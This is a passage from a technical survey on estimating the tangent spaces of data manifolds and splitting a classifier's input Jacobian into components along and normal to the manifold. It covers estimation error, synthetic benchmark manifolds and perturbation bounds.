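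This result concerns the exact density. In practice, Chen and colleagues estimate the density from n noisy samples by placing a smooth bump on each one and adding the bumps up. This adds an error of order (log n / n)^(2/(d+8)), whose exponent depends on the ambient dimension d instead of k. If we ignore the logarithm, halving this error takes about 45 times as much data for d = 3, and about 10¹⁵⁵ times as much for d = 1,024. The estimator in this form is therefore unusable on images, but Chen and colleagues note that a neural score network could supply the Hessian instead.

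They tested the method on a two-dimensional torus in three dimensions. With 10,000 samples, the largest principal angle stayed well below 45° for noise levels up to 0.5 and began to exceed it at 1. The method was more accurate than local PCA at every setting they tried, especially with few samples or a lot of noise. However, they set local PCA's neighbourhood size with a formula and did not search for the best one. They also evaluated both methods at points very close to the torus, as if an earlier step had already removed most of the noise. At σ = 0.05, these points were between 0.004 and 0.015 from the surface.

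### A metric that favours tangent steps

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, apply the second-derivative approach to diffusion models for images. They define the length of a small step v as ‖Hv‖, where H is the Jacobian of the learned score. Steps normal to the manifold count as longer than tangent steps because they change the score much more. The shortest path between two images under this metric tends to run parallel to the manifold.

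They used such paths to interpolate between pairs of images and between video frames, and reported more natural transitions than existing methods produced. They also used the metric to weaken the part of guidance normal to the data manifold, where guidance is the adjustment that makes an image match a text prompt more closely. This improved a standard measure of image quality without reducing how well the images matched their prompts. These results are good evidence that the estimated directions are useful, but they don't measure the angle between those directions and a known tangent space.

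A learned score is usually not the exact gradient of any function, so its Jacobian is not exactly symmetric. Saito and Matsubara therefore use singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. Singular values ignore sign, which can matter far from the manifold. Halfway between the circle and its centre, the exact Hessian's tangent eigenvalue is about +1/σ² and its normal eigenvalue is about −1/σ². Both singular values are about 1/σ², so they don't distinguish the two directions, but Chen and colleagues' rule still does.

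### Choosing the noise level

The noise level σ determines how much the data must vary along a direction for that direction to count as tangent. In the Gaussian example, I + σ²∇²log p_σ multiplies a tangent direction by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the data in that direction. For σ = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 if τ = 0.1, but only 0.2 if τ = 0.005. A small but real variation, such as a slight change in lighting, would then appear mostly normal to the manifold.

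Noise in the original data sets a lower limit on σ. If every pixel already has noise of standard deviation σ₀, the factor for normal directions is σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²), which is close to 0 only when σ is much larger than σ₀. The formula for P therefore requires σ to be well above σ₀ and well below the variation along the manifold. Stanczuk and colleagues tested their own method on a 25-dimensional sphere with added noise and found that it gave the correct dimension only when the data were tightly concentrated around the sphere.

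Curvature is another reason to keep σ small. The noisy copies of x have slightly different nearest points on the manifold, and the normal spaces at those points are tilted relative to the one at x. If the manifold has curvature κ, the tilt is about κσ. The scores are about 1/σ in each normal direction, so the tilt gives them a tangent part of about κ, which is negligible compared with the normal part only if κσ is much less than 1.

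### Errors in the learned score

The score is harder to learn at low noise levels because its values grow like 1/σ and change substantially over distances of about σ. To see how much error their method tolerates, Stanczuk and colleagues added random noise to the scores of a model trained on a 25-dimensional sphere. The drop in the singular values stayed visible in the right place when the added noise was less than half the length of the scores. These added errors were independent for each noisy copy of the input, whereas a trained network is more likely to make similar errors at neighbouring inputs. Similar errors could add up to a large singular value in a tangent direction.

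Li and colleagues show that samples from a diffusion model can concentrate on the manifold if the score's error is small compared with 1/σ², whereas recovering the density requires an error that goes to zero. Estimating a tangent space from noisy copies requires a more accurate score than concentration does. The copies are only about σ from the manifold in each normal direction, so the error has to be small compared with 1/σ.

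Where we evaluate the score also matters. At noise level σ, the training inputs lie about σ√d from clean images, so training at that level almost never includes a clean image. Stanczuk and colleagues evaluate the score at noisy copies of an image, which resemble the training inputs, but a Hessian computed at the clean image depends on how well the network extrapolates.

### Uneven density

If the data density changes along the manifold, the score has a tangent part even on a flat surface. A constant slope adds the same tangent vector to every column of S, which creates at most one false normal direction. A slope that varies between the noisy copies can create several.

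Stanczuk and colleagues tested how uneven data affects the estimated dimension by concentrating the data in one region of a 10-dimensional sphere. At two moderate levels of concentration, the diffusion model's highest estimate over 1,000 data points was the correct 10, while local PCA gave 5 and 4. At the strongest level, the diffusion model gave 7 and local PCA gave 3.

Taking the highest estimate is reasonable for finding the dimension of a connected manifold, because most errors make the estimate too low. It does not help with splitting a Jacobian, which requires a tangent space at each image. Many MNIST images gave estimates below the highest for their digit. If the estimate at an image is too low, some tangent directions are included in the normal space, and the network's response to them is counted as off-manifold sensitivity.

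*Recovering Weighted Tangent Geometry from a Single-Scale Score Field* (2026) proves that, where several branches of the data meet, exact scores at one noise level can determine the directions and weights of a limited number of branches. It supports this with synthetic tests in a few dimensions. The singular value decomposition would return only the flat space that the branches span together.

### Cost

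For a photograph with 150,528 input values, the method needs about 600,000 score evaluations, and the matrix S takes up about 360 gigabytes in single precision. The time for the singular value decomposition grows like d³. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, point out that this rules out images of the size that the image generator Stable Diffusion produces. Their alternative, FLIPD, estimates the dimension alone:

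k ≈ d + σ²(tr ∇s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²).

On a flat manifold with evenly spread data, the score at a data point is zero and the trace of its Jacobian is −(d − k)/σ², so the formula gives k. Multiplying the Jacobian by a few random vectors gives an estimate of the trace. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) prove in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that FLIPD is correct under realistic assumptions, though Kamkari and colleagues found that its estimates for images depend on the network's architecture. FLIPD can help choose how many tangent directions to keep, but it doesn't find the directions themselves.

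Stable Diffusion runs diffusion on the latent codes of an autoencoder, so its scores give normal directions in that latent space. Splitting a classifier's Jacobian in pixel space would require finding the tangent directions in the latent space and then mapping them to pixels with the decoder's Jacobian.

### Directions lost to memorization

A finite training set is a set of isolated points, so its dimension is zero. If a network learned the exact score of its training images, that score would point to the nearest training image at very low noise, and every direction would look normal. Diffusion models avoid this only if they generalise beyond their training images.

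Achilli and colleagues studied how the estimated dimension changes as the training set shrinks. They trained diffusion models on digits, clothing, small colour photographs, faces and churches, using from two images up to the full dataset. At a fixed low noise level, the estimated dimension was stable for training sets of around 10,000 images or more, declined gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero below that. They made these measurements around a single input, x = 0, so the decline could begin at a different training set size for real images.

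A simpler experiment showed which directions disappeared. The data lay in a flat 7-dimensional subspace of a 30-dimensional space, with a variance of 1 in two directions and 0.3 in the other five. As the noise level fell, a network trained on 500 points first showed a gap in its singular values at dimension 2, then at the correct dimension, 7, and finally at 5. The two directions with the most variation disappeared first because training points are farther apart in those directions, so falling noise separates them there first.

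This order is the most damaging for a Jacobian because the estimate would assign the largest variations in the data to the normal space, and a classifier that responds to them would appear sensitive off the manifold. Repeating the estimate at several noise levels can reveal the problem. Lowering σ should uncover fainter tangent directions, so an estimated dimension that starts to fall instead is a sign of memorization.

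## Datasets whose manifold is known by construction

Every method of estimating a tangent space adds error, so a classifier may appear to respond strongly off the manifold only because the estimated projection is tilted. Generating the data from a formula makes the projection P exact, so any strong off-manifold response must come from the network. Images sampled from a decoder also have exact tangent spaces, but simpler surfaces let us calculate how training changes the sensitivity along and off the manifold.

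### A linear model on a flat subspace

Suppose all the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace through the origin, and we train a linear model f(x) = wᵀx on them by gradient descent. The model's input gradient is w at every point, so its tangent and normal parts are exactly Pw and (I − P)w, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace.

The gradient of the training loss with respect to w is

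(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ′ xᵢ,

where ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output. This is a weighted sum of data points, so it lies in the subspace. Each update therefore changes Pw and leaves (I − P)w at its initial value, however long training lasts.

Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With learning rate η, the normal part then follows

(I − P)w ← (1 − ηλ)(I − P)w,

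so after T steps it has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)ᵀ, where the superscript T here is the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, 37% of the normal part remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000.

For example, suppose k = 10 and d = 1,000, the initial weights are drawn with variance 1/d, and the labels come from a linear function whose gradient has length 1 and lies in the subspace. Training without weight decay raises the tangent energy fraction from about 0.01 to about 0.50, because the squared tangent norm becomes 1 and the squared normal norm stays near 0.99. Doubling the initial weights gives a final fraction of 0.20, and starting from zero gives 1. All three trained models make the same predictions on the data.

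The result depends on the optimizer. Adam rescales each coordinate of an update separately, which can push the weights out of the subspace. If the data lie along the direction (1, 2), the loss gradient does too, but Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, so part of it is normal to the data. The result also requires the subspace to pass through the origin. If every data point has the same nonzero normal offset, training changes the weight in the direction of that offset.

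### ReLU networks on a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this argument to a network with h hidden units,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢᵀx, 0).

Training updates only the vectors wᵢ, whose entries start with variance 1/d, and each output weight uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√h or −1/√h. The loss gradient for each wᵢ is a weighted sum of data points, so (I − P)wᵢ never changes.

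At a point in the subspace, the normal part of the input gradient is the sum of uᵢ(I − P)wᵢ over the active units, those with a positive input. The normal parts of the weights don't affect which units are active there, so they remain independent random vectors. If a units are active, the expected squared length of the sum is

(a/h) · (d − k)/d.

Melamed and colleagues prove that the squared length is between half and twice this value, with each bound failing with probability at most exp(−(d − k)/16). If half the units are active and k is much smaller than d, the normal part of the gradient has a length between 0.5 and 1.

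This is large compared with the distances between images. If pixel values are of order 1, an image has length of order √d. The outputs at the training points closest to the decision boundary grow no faster than a power of log d, because the loss gradient almost vanishes once they are larger. A step normal to the manifold could therefore change the network's answer even if it is much shorter than the image.

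A large gradient doesn't guarantee this, since units can switch on or off along the way, so Melamed and colleagues prove it separately. They construct a single normal direction for all points in the subspace. A step one way along it turns positive outputs negative, and a step the other way does the reverse. The proof requires d − k to be at least 32(h − 1) ln(h²d), which allows at most three hidden units for 784 pixels. They call this requirement a limitation of their technique, and the bound on the gradient holds without it.

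In experiments that go beyond the theory, they trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on handwritten digits projected onto their first 32 principal components. At each of 200 points, they searched for the shortest step that changed the network's answer. They ran this search within the data's subspace, perpendicular to it, and in any direction. Reducing the initial weights of the first layer lengthened the perpendicular and unrestricted steps but had almost no effect on steps within the subspace. Adjusting the initial scale can therefore change normal sensitivity while holding tangent sensitivity nearly fixed, a control that correlational studies of the Jacobian norm lack.

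On a curved manifold, training leaves the weights unchanged only in directions perpendicular to the span of all the data, and there can be far fewer of these than there are normal directions at one point. A circle centred on the origin spans its whole plane, so training can change the weights in every direction of the plane, including the normal direction at each point. Melamed and colleagues leave open when their results extend to curved manifolds.

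### Concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) use two spheres centered at the origin in 500 dimensions, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.3. They sample points uniformly from each sphere by drawing a Gaussian vector and rescaling it to the sphere's radius.

At a point x, the only normal direction is radial, so

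P = I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²

and k = 499. Random noise is therefore almost entirely tangent here, the reverse of the usual situation for images. The class depends only on the distance from the centre, so an ideal classifier can have a purely normal gradient. Any tangent sensitivity is an error, though a small amount need not change the predicted class.

"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to distinguish between two concentric spheres. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A search that followed the gradient of the loss from a test point, rescaling the input after each step to keep it on its sphere, still found misclassified points on the data manifold. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, although the closest pair among 10,000 random points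 was 1.25 apart.

Such rare errors can be so close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around a pole. Even then it is small, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator relative to that pole, and a cap with little area still extends most of the way there. Without the constant, the formula gives a distance of 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one in ten million. In the 60 networks they trained, which covered three architectures, the measured distances were close to this limit.

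They also studied a network with squared hidden units, for which we can calculate the split exactly. After a rotation of the input, its output is

Σ αᵢzᵢ² − 1,

with the outer sphere as the positive class. The network is perfect if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. On the inner sphere, the normal part of the gradient has length 2Σαᵢzᵢ², and the squared tangent norm is

4[Σαᵢ²zᵢ² − (Σαᵢzᵢ²)²],

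which is four times the variance of the coefficients when coefficient i has weight zᵢ². The tangent part disappears everywhere only if all the coefficients are equal.

If the coefficients are normally distributed with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, about half of them are outside the allowed range. At a random point, however, the sum Σαᵢzᵢ² has mean 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the mean is about 10 standard deviations below the decision boundary at 1. The tangent energy fraction is about 0.12, far below the chance value of 0.998, but this small tangent part is enough for an attacker to find an error.

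Gilmer and colleagues found this pattern in practice. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. With unlimited training data, all 500 were inside it. Training a network that started with no errors reduced its average loss but had created errors by step 1,000.

### Circles and planes with more normal directions

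In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) consider these spheres undersampled and argue that the number of normal directions, d − k, is an important source of vulnerability. They ask when a classifier is correct at every point within a distance ε of the data manifold. These points form a d-dimensional tube, even if the manifold has only one or two dimensions.

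In one example, the classes are two concentric circles in the plane. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of straight segments, and separating the circles requires more segments when they are closer together. Radii of 1 and 1.3 require at least 5 segments, while radii of 1 and 1.01 require at least 23. The network's gradient is perpendicular to each segment, so it cannot be radial everywhere along the boundary. At the corners of a regular pentagon, the gradient is tilted 36° from the radial direction, which puts 35% of its squared length in the direction around the circle. With 23 sides, this share falls to 2%. The architecture therefore forces some sensitivity around the circle near the boundary, even though the ideal classifier has none. Adding x₁² + x₂² as a third input avoids this, because a single flat boundary can then separate the circles however small the gap.

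Their other example has two flat, parallel pieces. The first k coordinates vary over an interval, the last coordinate is 0 for one class and 2 for the other, and the remaining coordinates are always zero. P keeps the first k coordinates. Of the d − k normal directions, only the one along the last coordinate distinguishes the classes.

Let k = 2 and place training points on a square grid, with balls around them just large enough to cover the surface. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, these balls fill at most π/d of the tube with the same radius, or about 0.3% for d = 1,000. Training on worst-case steps inside the balls can therefore guarantee correct answers on the whole surface while covering almost none of the tube around it. The network may still be correct outside the balls, but this training doesn't guarantee it.

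A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the problem because a step in one of the unused normal directions adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so the nearest point stays the same. To be correct throughout the tube, this classifier needs fewer training points than a method guaranteed only inside the balls, by a factor of at least 2^(k/2), or at least 32 for k = 10. By contrast, a linear model trained by gradient descent keeps its initial weights in the unused directions.

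### The hidden manifold model

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, introduce a curved manifold for which they can calculate the course of training. They draw a vector c of k independent standard normal numbers and form the input

x = f(Fᵀc/√k),

where F is a k × d matrix and the function f acts on each coordinate separately. A second network with random weights computes the label from c, so the label depends only on the position on the manifold.

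If x = f(u) with u = Fᵀc/√k, the derivative of coordinate xⱼ with respect to the latent number cᵣ is f′(uⱼ)Fᵣⱼ/√k. These derivatives form a d × k matrix whose columns span the tangent space, as with any decoder. If f is the identity, the manifold is a flat subspace. If f is the sign function, as in several of their experiments, every input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The data then have no tangent space, so splitting a Jacobian requires a smooth f such as tanh.

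Their main result applies when d and k are both very large, the ratio k/d is fixed and the network has only a few hidden units. It also requires that no hidden unit's weights line up too closely with F. In this limit, the inputs to the hidden units have a joint normal distribution. Each coordinate f(u) then acts like a constant plus a multiple of u plus independent noise, even though c determines it completely. The noise-like part has variance

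E[f(u)²] − E[f(u)]² − E[u f(u)]²,

where u is a standard normal number. It makes up 36% of a coordinate's variance for the sign function, about 7% for tanh and none for the identity.

Bending the manifold affects this kind of network much as adding noise to every coordinate would. Training on a flat subspace does not change the weights in the d − k directions perpendicular to it, but on a bent manifold large weights in any direction add to the error, so training changes the weights in every direction.

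Goldt and colleagues derived equations for the test error during training, and these closely matched a single simulation with d = 10,000 and k = 100. The final error increased with k/d. They did not measure tangent and normal sensitivity separately, although both can be measured in this model if f is smooth.

### Counting linear regions along a curve

A ReLU network's Jacobian changes only where a hidden unit switches on or off. Tiwari and Konidaris counted these changes along two curves in the plane, the unit circle and a tractrix,

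(t − tanh t, 1/cosh t), for t between −3 and 3.

The unit tangent vector of the tractrix is (tanh t, −1/cosh t), up to sign. The curve has a cusp at t = 0, where it reverses direction, so it is not a smooth manifold there. The networks had 26 hidden units and learned a wave with six peaks and troughs along each curve.

The number of linear regions stayed close to 26 on both curves throughout training, but it was higher on the tractrix. Placing the circle in higher-dimensional input spaces hardly changed the count. This makes sense because a unit switches along the curve only if its pre-activation changes, which depends on the tangent part of its gradient, and the extra dimensions add only normal directions.

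Tiwari and Konidaris attribute the difference between the curves to a constant that measures how much projection onto the tangent space shrinks gradients. They define it as the largest norm of the tangent projection, but this is 1 for every manifold of dimension at least 1, so it can't differ between the curves. If gradients point in random directions, the average shrinkage is also the same for each curve, because projecting a random direction in the plane onto any line leaves the same average length. The difference may come from the positions of the boundaries or the way each curve affects training.

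### A perfect classifier with both kinds of gradient

Bordt and colleagues constructed a curve to show that perfect accuracy doesn't align gradients with the manifold. The curve mostly follows the edges of a cube in d dimensions. It moves along the first coordinate from −1/2 to 1/2, then along another coordinate, then back along the first, and so on. A few extra segments close the loop and make the curve travel as far along the first coordinate as along all the others combined. Rounding the corners makes the curve smooth.

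The perfect classifier's gradient always points along the first axis, so apart from the rounded corners, the tangent energy fraction is 1 on half of the curve and 0 on the other half. The average is therefore about 0.5 whatever the input dimension d, while the chance value for a curve is 1/d. With d = 1,000, the average would be 500 times the chance value, even though the gradient is perpendicular to the curve at half the points. Reporting how the fraction varies between data points, as well as its average, would reveal this split.

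### Rendered images with an ideal response

Images of a computer-generated object combine exact tangent spaces with a realistic task. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) rendered a cube in 41 × 41 pixel images, so d = 1,681. The cube can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so k = 6. Networks had to find the coordinates of three of its corners, which determine the others.

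Differentiating the image with respect to each of the six movements gives six tangent vectors. Put these in the columns of a matrix V, and P can be computed from V with the same formula used for a decoder's Jacobian. Avrutskiy defines the rotations relative to the cube's current position because a single set of rotation parameters for all positions fails at some of them.

To define the right response off the manifold, Avrutskiy uses an "oracle", a function that finds the cube whose image is closest to the input and returns its corners. For a small step v from a clean image, the closest cube moves by the amounts

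(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀv.

The oracle's directional derivative is zero in any direction normal to the manifold, so its gradients lie entirely in the tangent space. The definition depends on measuring distance in pixel values. For example, making the cube slightly brighter could change the oracle's output to a nearer cube, because a nearer cube covers more pixels and so also brightens the image.

Ordinary training gave a test error of 0.43%, relative to the spread of each coordinate, but the network's gradients looked like noise and had almost no overlap with the oracle's. Avrutskiy then added the correct derivatives along the six tangent directions to the training targets. The error fell to about 0.07%, but the gradients looked much the same, and a perturbation of length 0.02 could undo most of the improvement. Training on the tangent derivatives left the network's response in directions normal to the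 manifold largely uncorrected, as we would expect, since the data constrain only the tangent part.

To correct both parts, Avrutskiy trained networks to match the oracle's response in random directions of the full image space. The table compares this method with adding noise of standard deviation 0.055 to the training images. Vulnerability is how fast the relative error grows with distance in the worst direction.

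| Training | Weights | Test error | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 million | 2.5% | 18.3% |
| Oracle | 4 million | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Noise | 20 million | 4.9% | 25.1% |
| Oracle | 20 million | 0.5% | 7.9% |

The larger network was also trained for longer, but this helped only the oracle method. Tuning the noise level made the noise method more robust, but the best oracle network was still about twice as robust and several times as accurate.

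Training with noise pushes the network to give the same output after any small input change, including changes caused by the cube moving. Too much noise therefore makes the network start to miss real movements. Penalising the whole Jacobian caused the same problem, and vulnerability never fell below 18%. The oracle avoids this because it requires no response to normal steps and the correct response to tangent ones.

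Matching the oracle's first derivatives corrects the network only very close to clean images. Avrutskiy therefore also trained the network to match the second derivatives, which account for the manifold's curvature. The resulting network stayed robust under much stronger noise. At the highest noise level tested, σ = 0.25, the noisy images were about 10 units from the clean ones, roughly the diameter of the manifold.

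### Differences from real images

Real images vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so training changes the weights at least slightly in nearly every direction too. In linear regression with learning rate η, if the data have variance v along a principal component, each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight error in that direction by 1 − ηv. With η = 0.1 and v = 0.0001, 99% of the initial error remains after 1,000 steps, but only 37% after 100,000. The result for a flat subspace is therefore a good approximation for low-variance directions early in training, but becomes less accurate as training continues.

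Real image manifolds are also unlikely to be flat. Melamed and colleagues needed 153 principal components to capture 95% of the variance in handwritten digits, and 216 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Goldt and colleagues cite estimates of about 14 and 35 for the intrinsic dimensions of these datasets. Curvature would produce such a gap, though the gap may also partly reflect the estimates of intrinsic dimension, which are often too low. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image can be tangent at another, so training on the second image can change the network's normal sensitivity at the first.

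Gilmer and colleagues' theorem relies on points spread evenly over a sphere. If the data instead form tight clusters that are far apart, all the errors can lie in one small cluster, a long way from most of the data. A low error rate then doesn't imply that a typical image has an error nearby.

The labels are also simpler than those of photographs. On the spheres they depend only on the radius, in the hidden manifold model a small network computes them, and in the cube images every tangent direction changes the correct output. A classifier of photographs should ignore many tangent directions, such as a change of background, but no formula specifies which ones. Even with an exact P, we could measure how strongly such a classifier responds along the manifold, but we wouldn't know how strongly it should respond.

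## How errors in the tangent space distort the split

For photographs, researchers have to estimate the tangent projection P, and any error in the estimate P̂ moves some of the network's response from one part of the Jacobian to the other. The distortion depends on how far P̂ tilts from P and how strongly the network responds in the directions P̂ tilts towards. We derive the effect on the split below and take the bounds on the tilt from perturbation theory, which studies how a matrix's eigenvectors change when the matrix changes slightly.

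### One tangent and one normal direction

Suppose the data lie on a curve in the plane and the network has a single output. Let T be its derivative along the unit tangent vector t, and N its derivative along the unit normal vector n. If the estimated tangent direction is cos θ · t + sin θ · n, the measured squared tangent sensitivity is

(T cos θ + N sin θ)² = T² cos²θ + N² sin²θ + 2TN sin θ cos θ.

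If the estimate is equally likely to tilt either way, the last term averages to zero, which leaves T² cos²θ + N² sin²θ.

For N = 10T and θ = 10°, this average is 0.97T² + 3.02T², or about 4T². The squared tangent sensitivity is therefore about four times its true value, and three-quarters of it comes from normal sensitivity. The squared normal sensitivity is only 3% too low. At a single data point, the squared tangent sensitivity is either 7.4 or 0.57 times its true value, depending on the direction of the tilt.

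On average, the measured difference between the squared tangent and normal sensitivities is (T² − N²) cos 2θ for a tilt of θ. Random tilts below 45° therefore make the two sensitivities look more alike but don't reverse their order. Tilt also limits how large a ratio we can measure. Even if T is zero, the measured tangent sensitivity is N sin θ and the normal one is N cos θ, so the ratio of normal to tangent sensitivity is cot θ, which is 5.7 for a tilt of 10° and 1.7 for a tilt of 30°.

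Averaging over data points reduces the error only if the tilts have random signs. In the circle example, where the function 4x₁ + 3x₂ has a tangent energy fraction of 0.36 at (1, 0), a 10° tilt changes the fraction to 0.53 if it is towards the gradient, or 0.20 if it is away from it. The average of these is 0.37, close to the true value. But if every tilt is towards the gradient, the error doesn't average out. This could happen if neighbourhoods include some images of another class, because the tangent space estimated by local PCA would then tilt towards the difference between the classes, which is roughly where a classifier's gradient points.

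### Many dimensions

In higher dimensions, we can pair the directions of the true and estimated tangent spaces. If both have dimension k, and k is at most d/2, there are perpendicular unit tangent vectors t₁, …, t_k and perpendicular unit normal vectors n₁, …, n_k such that the vectors

cos θᵢ · tᵢ + sin θᵢ · nᵢ

form a basis of the estimated space. The θᵢ are the principal angles. With random signs, the measured squared tangent norm averages

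Σ (cos²θᵢ ‖Jtᵢ‖² + sin²θᵢ ‖Jnᵢ‖²).

The error therefore depends on how the network responds to the directions nᵢ. Suppose k = 10, d = 1,024, and the tangent and normal sensitivities per direction are both 1, but all of the normal response comes from 10 of the 1,014 normal directions. The true squared tangent norm is 10. If all ten tangent directions tilt by 10° towards normal directions that don't affect the network's output, the measured value is 9.7. If they tilt towards random normal directions, it averages 10. If they tilt towards the ten that produce the normal response, it is about 40.

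Pixel noise independent of the image tilts the estimated tangent space towards fairly random directions. Curvature is more worrying, because the manifold bends towards directions in which nearby data vary, and the network may have learned to respond to those directions.

Random tilts distort the split much less if the network is more sensitive along the manifold than off it. With the same k and d, if the per-direction sensitivities are 10 in the tangent space and 1 in the normal space, tilting every tangent direction by 10° towards random normal directions gives averages of about 9.8 and 1.01. A finding that a network responds more strongly along the manifold is therefore fairly robust to random tilts, but a finding that it hardly responds along the manifold requires accurate tangent spaces.

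### A bound from the largest principal angle

We can also bound the error without assuming random signs. The measured squared tangent norm differs from the true one by the trace of J(P̂ − P)Jᵀ. If the two spaces have the same dimension, the nonzero eigenvalues of P̂ − P come in pairs, sin θᵢ and −sin θᵢ. The trace is therefore at most sin θ_max · ‖J‖² in size, where θ_max is the largest principal angle. Dividing by ‖J‖² gives

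|measured energy fraction − true energy fraction| ≤ sin θ_max.

For a tilt of 10°, the limit is 0.174. The circle example nearly reaches it, with an error of 0.173 when the tilt is towards the gradient.

The length fraction, which is the square root of the energy fraction, has the same error limit because ‖JP̂‖ and ‖JP‖ differ by at most ‖J(P̂ − P)‖. The limit on the length fraction is more useful when the fraction is small. If a network's true length fraction is 0.1, the chance value, a 10° tilt can raise the measured fraction to at most about 0.27.

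Perturbation theory relates θ_max to the error in the matrix that supplies the tangent directions. For local PCA, let C be an ideal covariance matrix whose k leading eigenvectors span the true tangent space, and let Ĉ be the matrix computed from the data. *Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022) gives the bound

sin θ_max ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ_k − λ_{k+1}),

where λ_k and λ_{k+1} are eigenvalues of C, and the norm here is the largest singular value. It is a variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem, a classical result from 1970 whose denominator mixes eigenvalues of C and Ĉ. To replace that denominator, the proof uses the fact that no eigenvalue moves by more than ‖Ĉ − C‖. Whenever the bound is below 1, at least half the gap between the eigenvalues therefore remains.

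If the error is 5% of the gap, sin θ_max is at most 0.1, so the error in either fraction is also at most 0.1. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) prove a similar bound for all the principal angles together in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. They also give a two-dimensional example in which the bound is twice the true value, so it can't be improved by more than a factor of 2 in general.

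The true gap is unknown, but the theorem is symmetric in C and Ĉ, so we can use the gap between the eigenvalues of Ĉ instead. Estimating ‖Ĉ − C‖ is harder. Resampling the neighbours estimates the error from having few of them, but misses the error from curvature, which affects every sample in the same way.

The largest angle can also overstate the overall error. Kaslovsky and Meyer note that a small gap suggests the estimated space contains a direction perpendicular to the true tangent space. In that case θ_max is 90° and the bound is uninformative, even if the other nine of ten directions are exact. Researchers should therefore report all the principal angles when the true tangent space is known.

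### Choosing the wrong dimension

If the estimated dimension is too small, some tangent directions count as normal, and if it is too large, some normal directions count as tangent. The table shows both effects for a network with k = 10, d = 1,024, and a sensitivity of 10 in every tangent direction and 1 in every normal direction. The estimated space has no other error, so it either lies within the true tangent space or contains it.

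| Assumed k | Tangent energy fraction | Chance value, k/d | Tangent sensitivity per direction | Normal sensitivity per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.5% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 (correct) | 50% | 1.0% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 50% | 2.0% | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 54% | 9.8% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 557 | 77% | 54% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The last row sets k to the number of directions that the 95% variance rule kept in the earlier example of noisy neighbours. It has the highest energy fraction in the table, but the apparent tangent sensitivity per direction is only 1.7 times the normal sensitivity per direction, instead of 10 times. Overestimating k therefore increases the apparent total tangent response but reduces the apparent response per direction.

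Adding directions to a subspace never shortens a vector's projection onto it, so the energy fraction can rise but not fall as the subspace grows, even if the subspace has nothing to do with the data. In a d-dimensional input space, each additional random direction captures on average 1/d of a vector's squared length. Raw fractions from studies that use different subspace dimensions k therefore can't be compared directly.

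The bound from the largest principal angle does not help when the estimated and true tangent spaces have different dimensions. The larger space always contains a vector perpendicular to the smaller one, so the largest singular value of P̂ − P is 1. *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection* (2026) observes that most perturbation bounds compare only matrices of the same rank. It extends the analysis to projections of different ranks, so that the error includes the effect of choosing the wrong dimension as well as sampling noise.

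### Comparisons with other subspaces

Researchers can't calculate these errors for real images because the true tangent space is unknown, but they can test whether a result has another explanation.

The simplest comparison replaces the estimated tangent space with random subspaces of the same dimension, k. This checks whether the tangent space captures a high fraction of the Jacobian's energy merely because k is large. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies this control to directions in a network's parameter space and reports the ratio of the observed projection to the average projection onto five random subspaces. For a Jacobian, the expected energy fraction in a random subspace is k/d, where d is the input dimension, so drawing the subspaces is optional.

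Comparing a length fraction with its chance value can change how the result is interpreted. At layer 30 of the language model OLMo-2 7B, Mackey and colleagues measured a length fraction of 0.154, against a chance value of 0.161, so the tangent space there captured slightly less of the Jacobian than a random subspace would.

A stricter comparison uses global PCA, which gives every data point the same k directions. It rules out that the network simply responds to the directions in which the whole dataset varies most. This concern is realistic, since *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* reports that in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a relatively small number of principal components came to explain a significant fraction of the Jacobian's variance.

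Local tangent spaces often overlap with the directions found by global PCA, and for that reason alone they could capture more of the Jacobian than the random baseline does. If global PCA captures as much of the Jacobian as the local estimate, the experiment provides no evidence that the network follows the manifold's local shape. A similar test uses the tangent space of a different, randomly chosen image, which keeps the type of estimator the same.

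### Testing the estimated directions

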